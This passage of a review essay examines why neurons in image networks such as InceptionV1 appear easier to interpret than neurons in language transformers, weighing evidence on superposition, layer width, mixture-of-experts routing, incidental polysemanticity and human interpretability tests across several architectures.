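To compare a layer's width with the number of concepts it represents, we would need to know how many concepts there are. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, showing that a layer of m neurons holds more than m features requires recovering more than m features from its activations with a stated method. Listing what each neuron responds to doesn't establish how many features there are or how their directions are arranged.

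The number of units in a sparse autoencoder is not a count of a layer's concepts, even though each active unit is supposed to correspond to one feature, because the researcher chooses that number before training. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton used two units per neuron for InceptionV1's first layer, four for the next two layers, and eight for mixed3a and mixed3b. Bricken and colleagues also used eight units per neuron in the autoencoder they studied most closely, for a language model with 512 neurons. Treating these sizes as counts would imply that mixed3b and the language model have the same number of concepts per neuron.

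Counting only the features that appear in repeated runs doesn't solve the problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski's count of such features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B was about seven times as high with wider transcoders and a different training method. Adding units until no new interpretable ones appear may not work either, because a larger autoencoder may just divide existing concepts more finely. For example, neuron 376 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer responds to the boundaries of objects, more strongly when one side has fur. An autoencoder appeared to split it into a detector for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Whether these are one concept or two depends on how narrowly we define a concept.

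### Features without a neuron in InceptionV1

Even without counting concepts, we can look for features that have no neuron of their own. Finding them would suggest that image networks have too few neurons as well. Gorton trained autoencoders on activations from the first five layers of InceptionV1, then looked at images from ten evenly spaced levels of each unit's activation, so the results don't depend only on the strongest examples.

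Some of the units matched the known curve neurons in mixed3b. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations between those of the neurons. The autoencoder also split a "double curve" neuron, number 359, which responds to curves facing two very different directions. It learned one unit for each direction and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty for many active units, the third unit's maximum activation fell and the other two units' maximums rose, so the third was probably an imperfection of the autoencoder.

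The units that fill the gaps are weaker evidence of a shortage of neurons than they seem. Orientation varies continuously, and two neighbouring curve neurons that both fire weakly can indicate an angle between them. An autoencoder with eight units per neuron might therefore divide this range more finely even if the layer has enough neurons to represent curves. A neuron in the second layer is stronger evidence, because the patterns the autoencoder found in it are harder to see as parts of a single concept. Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify this neuron, and the autoencoder divided it into brightness gradients at several angles, contrasts between colours, and complex edge-like patterns.

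Gorton described the work as a very early report of examples and did not try to show that they were typical. The first autoencoders covered only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b. Later ones, trained on all the branches of mixed3b together, revealed many features spread across branches, which the first ones could not have found. The features most concentrated in a single branch tended to be curve detectors. Researchers studied the curve neurons more closely than any others in InceptionV1, so the network's reputation for interpretability may come in large part from a family of features that is unusually easy to locate.

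### Better directions than neurons

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) looked for interpretable directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The layer has 256 neurons, more than 25 for each category. If the number of categories determined how crowded a layer is, this one would not be crowded.

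Klindt and colleagues scored each neuron by the visual similarity of the five images that excited it most, as measured with another image network. They checked this measure against the choices of people who saw images that strongly excite a neuron and then picked which of two new images would also excite it. The measure matched people's choices reasonably well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, so they concentrated on an early layer. They then grouped activation vectors with a standard clustering algorithm and treated the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the neurons.

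They also added the activations of every pair of neurons. Most of the sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, as expected, but a good fraction scored higher. Some features therefore seem easier to see in the sum of two neurons than in either neuron alone.

Neither result shows that the layer was short of neurons. The directions scored equally well whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them, and 128 directions can all be at right angles in a layer of 256 neurons. Scherlis and colleagues point out that even when features have perpendicular directions, neurons can be polysemantic if those directions don't lie along the neuron axes. The directions also scored better than the neurons in an untrained network with random weights, which had not learned to store any features. The clusters group images that produce similar activations, and even a random network tends to give similar images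 similar activations. However, Klindt and colleagues found that colour best predicted the untrained network's responses, while the category of the image became more important after training.

### Adding neurons to small networks

A shortage of neurons matters less if combinations of neurons can represent features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with eight features and five neurons. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for all eight features. The 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small form about 4.7 million pairs. The layer could never use all of them at once without confusion, but with so many pairs available, a network with rare features might do well without a neuron for each.

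Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, whose small networks recover 512 compressed features, also varied the number of neurons. They counted a neuron as clean if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features. Wider networks had more clean neurons. The loss also fell with width until there were more neurons than features, after which adding neurons mainly increased the number of clean ones. At those larger widths, networks they steered towards clean neurons did better than networks they didn't steer.

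Jermyn and colleagues therefore tentatively suggested that networks form mixed neurons to compensate for having too few neurons. This supports the explanation from layer width, but other results from the same experiments complicate it. The share of clean neurons was highest with one neuron per feature and fell in wider networks, perhaps because the widest ones needed longer training. Many neurons could also be clean in networks with fewer neurons than features, if training started from strongly negative constants.

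Besides separating features, extra neurons could represent each feature more accurately. Interference from other features could produce false signals, and weak signals were more likely to be false. A single ReLU neuron can filter out weak signals, but its output is then slightly wrong for strong ones because it has only one bend. Two neurons for the same feature could filter out weak signals and still represent strong ones accurately. A network might therefore use extra neurons to represent its existing features more precisely before using one for a rarer feature.

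Even the cleanest networks kept a group of mixed neurons, each of which responded to most of the features. Together, these neurons raised every output slightly in proportion to its input. Their number roughly matched the size of the input, with 33 for an input of 32 numbers, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128, and adding neurons to the layer would not remove them. If the same were true of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, about a quarter of the neurons in each layer would be mixed, however few concepts the layer had to represent. Nobody has shown this for GPT-2 small, and real layers do much more than recover compressed features.

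Widening a real layer also adds many weights. The two weight matrices of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small have about 4.7 million weights. A layer with one neuron for each of a million concepts would need about 1.5 billion, roughly 12 times as many as the whole model has. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the number of weights by removing connections at random, but even modest reductions made the loss much worse. Larger models don't necessarily have more interpretable neurons, and tests with people found no such improvement in image networks.

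### Models that compute only some of their neurons

A mixture-of-experts model can have many more neurons without computing all of them for every token. Elhage and colleagues had argued that a model that computes only the features present would have less reason to use superposition. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of tokens and never together. One mixed neuron for both fires on 2% of tokens, while two clean neurons each fire on 1%. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every token, so two neurons take twice the computation of one. If the model computed only the neurons that fire, both options would take the same amount of computation, and the clean neurons would avoid confusion between the features. Mixture-of-experts models get only part of this benefit, because the router selects whole blocks of neurons and the model computes every neuron in the selected blocks.

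In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction in small artificial networks. Each network had 20 dimensions in which to store 100 features. One kept the 20 dimensions together, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided network stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts grew.

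The undivided network still had the lowest loss at every feature frequency, although the difference shrank with more experts. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore came from representing fewer features. Chaudhari and colleagues also give a construction in which a network with enough experts needs no superposition, but it requires an expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and five present at a time, that is about 75 million experts. They describe the divided networks as more monosemantic, but mean only that these have less superposition. The stored numbers pass through no activation function, so the experiment doesn't show whether individual neurons are easier to interpret.

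In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 language models, some mixture-of-experts and some ordinary, using the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues had applied to Pythia. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, kinds of computer code and elements of the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer, and on every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result.

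The best single neuron in an expert often detected a concept almost perfectly, while the best one in an ordinary model often did much worse. The difference shrank as the probes used more neurons. Models that activated a smaller fraction of their experts did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter. Some whole experts were also very specialised. One in the Qwen model responded to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

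Two parts of the method could have inflated the experts' scores. Searching every expert in every layer gives many more chances to find a good neuron than searching every layer of an ordinary model, so some of the best results will be partly luck. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, since an expert never processes the others. They began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but this selection can change the balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Unless they rebalanced the examples after this step, some high scores may be due more to the router than to the neurons.

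Herbst and colleagues argue that selective routing matters more than size. Their main evidence is that OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion on each token, did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B. But two models with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of neurons, because a neuron needs fewer weights when the residual stream is narrower. Like the word-pair test on Gemma 4, the comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having more neurons from the effect of keeping most of them inactive.

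Korznikov and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of layer width from that of limiting how many neurons could be active. In their small models trained on children's stories, width alone helped much less than the limit did.

### Neurons that become mixed by chance

A layer with enough neurons doesn't need to mix unrelated features, but training might mix them anyway. Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, which they call incidental polysemanticity. They explain the mechanism in an earlier forum report, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

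A network starts with random weights, so by chance one neuron will respond slightly more to a given feature than the others do, and training strengthens this response. In one model, a penalty on activations shrinks all the weights at the same rate, while the benefit of representing the feature makes larger weights grow faster. The smaller weights disappear, leaving one neuron to represent the feature. If that neuron also started with the strongest response to another feature, it may end up representing both.

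Whether sharing a neuron causes errors depends on the signs of the two features' weights. Suppose feature 1 has a weight of 1 on a neuron and feature 2 has a weight of −1. When only feature 1 is present, the network's outputs for the two features are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Both are correct, so training creates no pressure to separate the features. If both weights were positive, the outputs would interfere, and training would push at least one of the features off the neuron.

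With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

n²/(4m).

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected mixed neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
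| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

The networks they trained, which had between 256 and 4,096 neurons, followed this formula fairly well. With 256 features, a network would need more than 16,384 neurons for the expected number of mixed neurons to fall below one. The number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of features, so removing every mixed neuron by adding neurons would be impractical for a large model.

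The share of mixed neurons, (n/m)²/4, depends only on the number of features per neuron, n/m. With ten neurons per feature, only 0.25% of neurons would be mixed, whatever the layer's size. So this account also predicts cleaner neurons in a network with more neurons per concept. If this is why InceptionV1's neurons are cleaner, the pattern would look much like the one that a shortage of neurons in transformers would produce.

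The formula comes from a very simple model in which each training example contains a single feature, so the two features on a mixed neuron never occur together. One reader of the forum report predicted that far fewer neurons would be mixed if they could. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together. That seems reasonable for text in different languages, but less so for properties that many photographs share.

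The model is also hard to apply to InceptionV1 because its mixed neurons can have values of opposite signs, and ReLU neurons can't be negative. Gated neurons can, so in principle this kind of accidental mixing could affect recent language models more than InceptionV1 or the ReLU transformers that Geva and colleagues studied. The forum report suggests that features that never occur in the same context could also share a neuron harmlessly, which would not require negative activations.

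The forum report also proposes a way to separate features that share a neuron by chance. The method is to copy the neuron, halve the output weights so that the two copies together do what the original did, add a little noise to their input weights, and continue training. The copies might then diverge until each responds to only one of the features. If both copies still responded to a mix of features, a shortage of neurons would be a more likely cause, though the copies might just have needed more training.

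## Image transformers and recurrent text models: changing one factor at a time

Researchers who build small artificial networks can change one factor at a time. InceptionV1 and a language transformer differ in data, architecture, activation function, training objective and size, so comparing only these two can't show which difference matters. Other networks combine these features differently. Vision transformers have attention and GELU neurons but work on images. CLIP, which matches images with captions, comes in a version with convolutions and ReLU. Recurrent networks process text but aren't transformers.

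### One human test for nine image networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same test with people on units from nine image networks to find out whether larger networks have more interpretable units. One might expect this if a larger network can reserve a unit for each feature. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and chose which of two new images fitted the strongly activating set better. Random guessing would give the right answer half the time.

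More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, roughly 85 per network. About 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

Six of the networks are convolutional and use ReLU: GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 and three versions of ResNet-50. One ResNet-50 is ordinary, one was trained to resist small deliberate changes to the image, and one was trained on captions, like CLIP. ConvNeXt-B is convolutional but uses GELU. The remaining two, ViT-B and a CLIP version of it, are transformers with GELU.

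When the reference images were photographs, all nine networks scored around 80%, including ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B at 80%. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest of the nine, with 6.8 million parameters. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million, both scored lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none was large enough to matter in practice, by their threshold of 10 percentage points.

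In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Its average scores for networks had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones, so they could extend the test to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores. Among the nine networks from the human study, the three with GELU ranked together at the opposite end from GoogLeNet. GELU might be the reason, but these three are also newer and differ from GoogLeNet in many other ways.

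ConvNeXt-B shows how easy it is to score well on the test. Its GELU neurons sit inside each block, in a layer four times as wide as the block's output. But the ConvNeXt units that Zimmermann and colleagues show as examples come from block outputs and from convolutions with no activation function directly after them. These units have no privileged basis, so we shouldn't expect them to be easier to interpret than random directions. The network still scored only a little below GoogLeNet. Training may have aligned these units with features for some other reason, but people might also have scored nearly as well on random directions, which the study did not include. The 2013 results of Szegedy and colleagues make the second explanation plausible.

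The scores also depend on using the most extreme images. When participants chose between two images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top and bottom, scores for the ordinary and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 fell sharply. With generated reference images, participants did little better than chance on ResNet-50. Units that were easy in the first version of the test were not reliably easy in the harder versions. Like the transformer neurons in Gemma, these units look clearest when they fire most strongly.

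The same data allow a direct test of whether sparse activation makes units easier to interpret. If it does, units that stay silent on more images should score higher. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation overall, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.13 for GoogLeNet to 0.40 for the CLIP ResNet. A unit's depth in the network also predicted little. GoogLeNet's scores rose slightly, but not significantly, towards the later layers, whereas Elhage and colleagues had reported that InceptionV1's neurons become more mixed with depth. The forced-choice task may be too easy to reveal a second meaning that shows up in weaker activations.

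### The objection to comparing networks by their neurons

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) argue in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that comparisons like this are unreliable if some networks have more superposition than others. A network that spreads its features over many neurons will score badly when its neurons are judged one at a time, even if people would easily understand its features.

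To test this, they compared neurons with learned directions in ResNet-50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks with ReLU. They started with 80 neurons from each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the layer's activations on those images as sums of ten patterns with no negative entries. They used the pattern that was strongest in the most images as the learned direction. Participants then took Zimmermann and colleagues' test, with images chosen either for the neuron or for the learned direction.

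A first run showed that people could sometimes solve a trial by elimination. If the least activating images all show monkeys, a new picture of a monkey is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit detects. Colin and colleagues therefore chose the least activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the most activating ones, or from closely related categories. They recruited 481 people across all their experiments. With this control in place, the average scores were:

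| Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The neurons in VGG16 and ResNet-50 were about equally interpretable, but the learned directions were easier to interpret in ResNet-50, and the difference was statistically significant. The directions in ResNet-50 were also spread over more neurons. On a scale where 1 means that a direction lies along a single neuron's axis, they averaged 0.40, compared with 0.45 in VGG16. The advantage of learned directions over neurons grew with depth in both networks.

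Some of this advantage may come from how the directions were found. Klindt and colleagues' clusters beat neurons even in an untrained network, and factorization groups images in a similar way. Colin and colleagues did not compare against an untrained network or random directions, and they admit that their control for categories only partly succeeded. Both of their networks use ReLU, so the study can't show whether neurons do worse relative to learned directions in networks with GELU.

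The objection is decisive if the aim is to find out which network people can understand best. It matters less for the puzzle about InceptionV1, because that puzzle concerns neurons. If a network's neurons score badly because it has more superposition, the low score reflects one of the proposed explanations for the gap.

The chance level also differs between networks, which is a more awkward problem. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of Zimmermann and colleagues but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range. These should tell participants almost nothing, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B, presumably by elimination. Compared with these baselines, ResNet-50's original score of 83% is about 23 points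 higher and ViT-B's 80% is about 26 points higher, so the ranking reverses.

How to correct for the baseline is debatable, though. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B gained 26 of a possible 46. The ReLU network leads by three points on raw scores, and the transformer leads by about as much on points gained. As a share of the possible gain, a measure that is not from the paper, they are tied at about 57%. Any real difference between the two is probably small.

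### Looking at neurons in vision transformers

For vision transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues used only units from the MLP layers. They were following Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, who had found these layers the easiest to visualize in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022). A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In ViT-B/16, each patch has a vector of 768 numbers, which each MLP layer expands to 3,072 GELU neurons.

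Ghiasi and colleagues made feature visualizations for vision transformers, as the Circuits group had done for InceptionV1. For MLP neurons, the images showed edges and textures in early layers and whole objects in later ones, much as in convolutional networks. One neuron in layer 5 appeared to respond to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active on the gravel patches but not on the lizard. They got recognizable images from a wide range of models, 38 in all.

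The same method failed on the attention layers. Images generated for individual entries of the keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to move information between patches, were mostly fine-grained noise. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to width, because a vector of 768 numbers has to hold many concepts, while the 3,072 neurons have more room to keep them apart. But the attention vectors also have no privileged basis, so their entries should be hard to interpret at any width. Since the neurons and the attention vectors differ in both width and basis, this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

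The examples show that a transformer with GELU can have neurons with recognizable meanings, but Ghiasi and colleagues did not count how many do. Zimmermann and colleagues declined to use Ghiasi and colleagues' method because one of its steps adds large amounts of noise to the image, which makes the procedure partly a random search. Without that step, the images became unintelligible. The images may therefore not be equivalent to those from InceptionV1.

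*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that people found learned features more interpretable than neurons throughout three vision transformers (an ordinary ViT, CLIP and DINOv2). The models had features for edges and curves, as convolutional networks do, and others that respond to a patch's position, which resemble the position neurons in OPT.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for convolutional networks. Dreyer and colleagues used a CLIP-like model to turn each unit's top images into vectors, then scored the unit by how similar those vectors were. These automated scores agreed well with people's judgements. In the layer just before the classifier, units in ResNets scored as clearer than units in vision transformers. Dreyer and colleagues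 attribute this to ReLU, which lets one link a high activation to a specific pattern in the input. In the standard vision transformer, the layer before the classifier is the end of the residual stream and has no activation function. If they scored those units, they compared neurons with residual-stream coordinates, which have no privileged basis, as some of the earlier studies of language models did.

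Two of their other results compare more similar networks. ResNet-18, which is narrower than the larger ResNets, had more polysemantic units, as expected if width matters. They also trained networks with a penalty on activations, which made units more specific and less polysemantic. Because this experiment changed the training but not the architecture, it is better evidence that activation sparsity helps than the correlations across units that Zimmermann and colleagues measured. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar benefit in a text transformer when they let only eight neurons per layer fire.

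### An image network that learns from captions

InceptionV1 learned from category labels, while CLIP learned from captions, which mention celebrities, places, brands and moods. If learning from language makes neurons hard to interpret, CLIP's neurons should be harder to interpret than a classifier's.

Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, including several of the Circuits researchers, studied the convolutional version of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). This network uses ReLU, and it uses attention only in a final step that combines the positions of the image. They examined neurons late in the network, using generated images and the images that activated each neuron most. One neuron responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Other neurons respond to particular public figures or to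 regions of the world. The neuron for Donald Trump also fires, more weakly, for people who worked closely with him.

A photograph, a drawing and a written word have almost no visual features in common, so a rater who didn't recognise Spider-Man might wrongly call the Spider-Man neuron polysemantic. Raters could make the same mistake with CLIP's vision transformer. Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron there that responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, which they interpreted as a neuron for morbidity, and another that responds to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players, which they interpreted as a neuron for music. They did not find such neurons in vision transformers trained as classifiers.

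Zimmermann and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP version, which have nearly the same architecture and activation function but different training data and objectives. The two scored about the same on average, so training on captions doesn't seem to have made the neurons harder to interpret overall. In the CLIP version, though, units in later layers were noticeably easier to interpret than those in earlier ones.

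CLIP looks less interpretable when judged by its learned features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers, showed people images that activate a feature, and asked them to click where the feature would be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, an ordinary classifier, ViT-B, scored 86 and CLIP scored 79.7. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two Meta models trained on images without labels or captions, scored 71 and 79.6. CLIP's training may have made its features somewhat harder for people to locate, but captions can't be the whole reason, because the DINO models did no better. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to locate than those spread across it.

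### Recurrent networks that read text

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one piece at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, at every step. The common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), computes separately for each entry of the state, or cell, how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. It then passes each entry through tanh, a function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Because these operations act on each cell separately, LSTM cells have a privileged basis.

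In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. To find out what a cell tracks, they coloured each character of a text according to the cell's value. One cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. Another changed steadily from the start of a line to its end, so the network could use it to predict the line break. In the models trained on code, some cells tracked how deeply a statement was nested, and one fired inside comments.

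In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. He based this informal estimate on reading coloured text, which makes it easy to miss a cell with a clear but subtle meaning. Still, most of the cells he looked at had no obvious meaning, even though the networks had no attention or MLP layers and used neither ReLU nor GELU.

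The best-known single unit in a recurrent network tracks sentiment, and it was found by a different method. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, describes a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushed it to use few units. One unit had far more influence than the others. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified about 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that could use all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at a high value while the network generated new reviews, the reviews were positive, and when they fixed it at a low value, the reviews were negative.

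This method resembles the sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues later used on Pythia, and it has the same limits. It can't show what share of the units are clean, or that the sentiment unit responds only to sentiment.

The clean units in these networks track features that are common or important in their training text. Line endings and quotation marks occur throughout a novel, and whether the writer is pleased affects much of a product review. This fits the theory that common and important features are the most likely to get their own neurons, but Karpathy, Radford and their co-authors did not measure how often any feature occurred, and the features people recognise fastest are probably common anyway.

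### The networks side by side

The table also includes three kinds of text transformer covered in earlier sections. The percentages come from different tests, and only those marked "human test" are comparable with one another.

| Network | Images or text | Transformer | Activation function | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | images | no | ReLU | none of the other eight networks easier to interpret in the human test |
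| ResNet-50 | images | no | ReLU | 83% in the human test |
| ResNet-50, CLIP version | images with captions | no | ReLU | about 80% in the human test; related network has neurons for people and places |
| ConvNeXt-B | images | no | GELU | below InceptionV1 in the human test, by a small margin |
| ViT-B | images | yes | GELU | 80% in the human test |
| ViT-B, CLIP version | images with captions | yes | GELU | about 80% in the human test; neurons for concepts such as music |
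| LSTMs on characters | text | no | tanh and gates | about 5% of cells clearly interpretable |
| LSTM variant on product reviews | text | no | tanh and gates | one unit nearly as accurate on sentiment as all 4,096 |
| One-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | text | yes | ReLU | meaning of the median neuron impossible to guess |
| Transformers up to 40 layers (Elhage and colleagues) | text | yes | GELU | about 35% of neurons interpretable |
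| The same sizes with SoLU (Elhage and colleagues) | text | yes | SoLU with LayerNorm | about 60% of neurons interpretable |

Among the image networks, neither attention nor GELU had a large effect on how well people did on the human test. ViT-B has both and came within three points of ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-B, which has GELU but no attention, was also close. The test is too lenient to exclude a moderate effect, but these results make it unlikely that attention or GELU alone turns readable neurons into unreadable ones. Judging by the CLIP version of ResNet-50, learning from captions doesn't either. Among the text models, the LSTMs have mostly obscure units even though they aren't transformers, and so does the one-layer model even though it uses ReLU.

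That leaves the data as the most obvious difference between the two halves of the table, but the tests differ too. A score of 80% in the human test doesn't mean that 80% of a network's units are interpretable, since random guessing scores 50%. A unit with two meanings can also score perfectly if its strongest images all show one of them. Bricken and colleagues judged neurons across their whole range of activation, so we can't tell from the table whether text makes neurons harder to interpret or whether researchers tested the text models more strictly.

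The missing comparison is one test on an image network and a language model that are otherwise alike. ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 small are a nearly ideal pair because both have 12 blocks, 768 dimensions in the residual stream and 3,072 GELU neurons per MLP layer. The sorting test that Shabalin and Piotrowski used on Gemma would work on both, using image patches for ViT-B/16 and text excerpts for GPT-2 small. The examples would come from the whole range of activations as well as the strongest ones. Adding InceptionV1 to the test would show how much its architecture and ReLU contribute.

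If the neurons in ViT-B/16 turned out to be much easier to interpret than those in GPT-2 small, the difference would have to come mostly from the data or the training objective. Separating those two would take a third network, a transformer of the same size trained to predict the next piece of an image.
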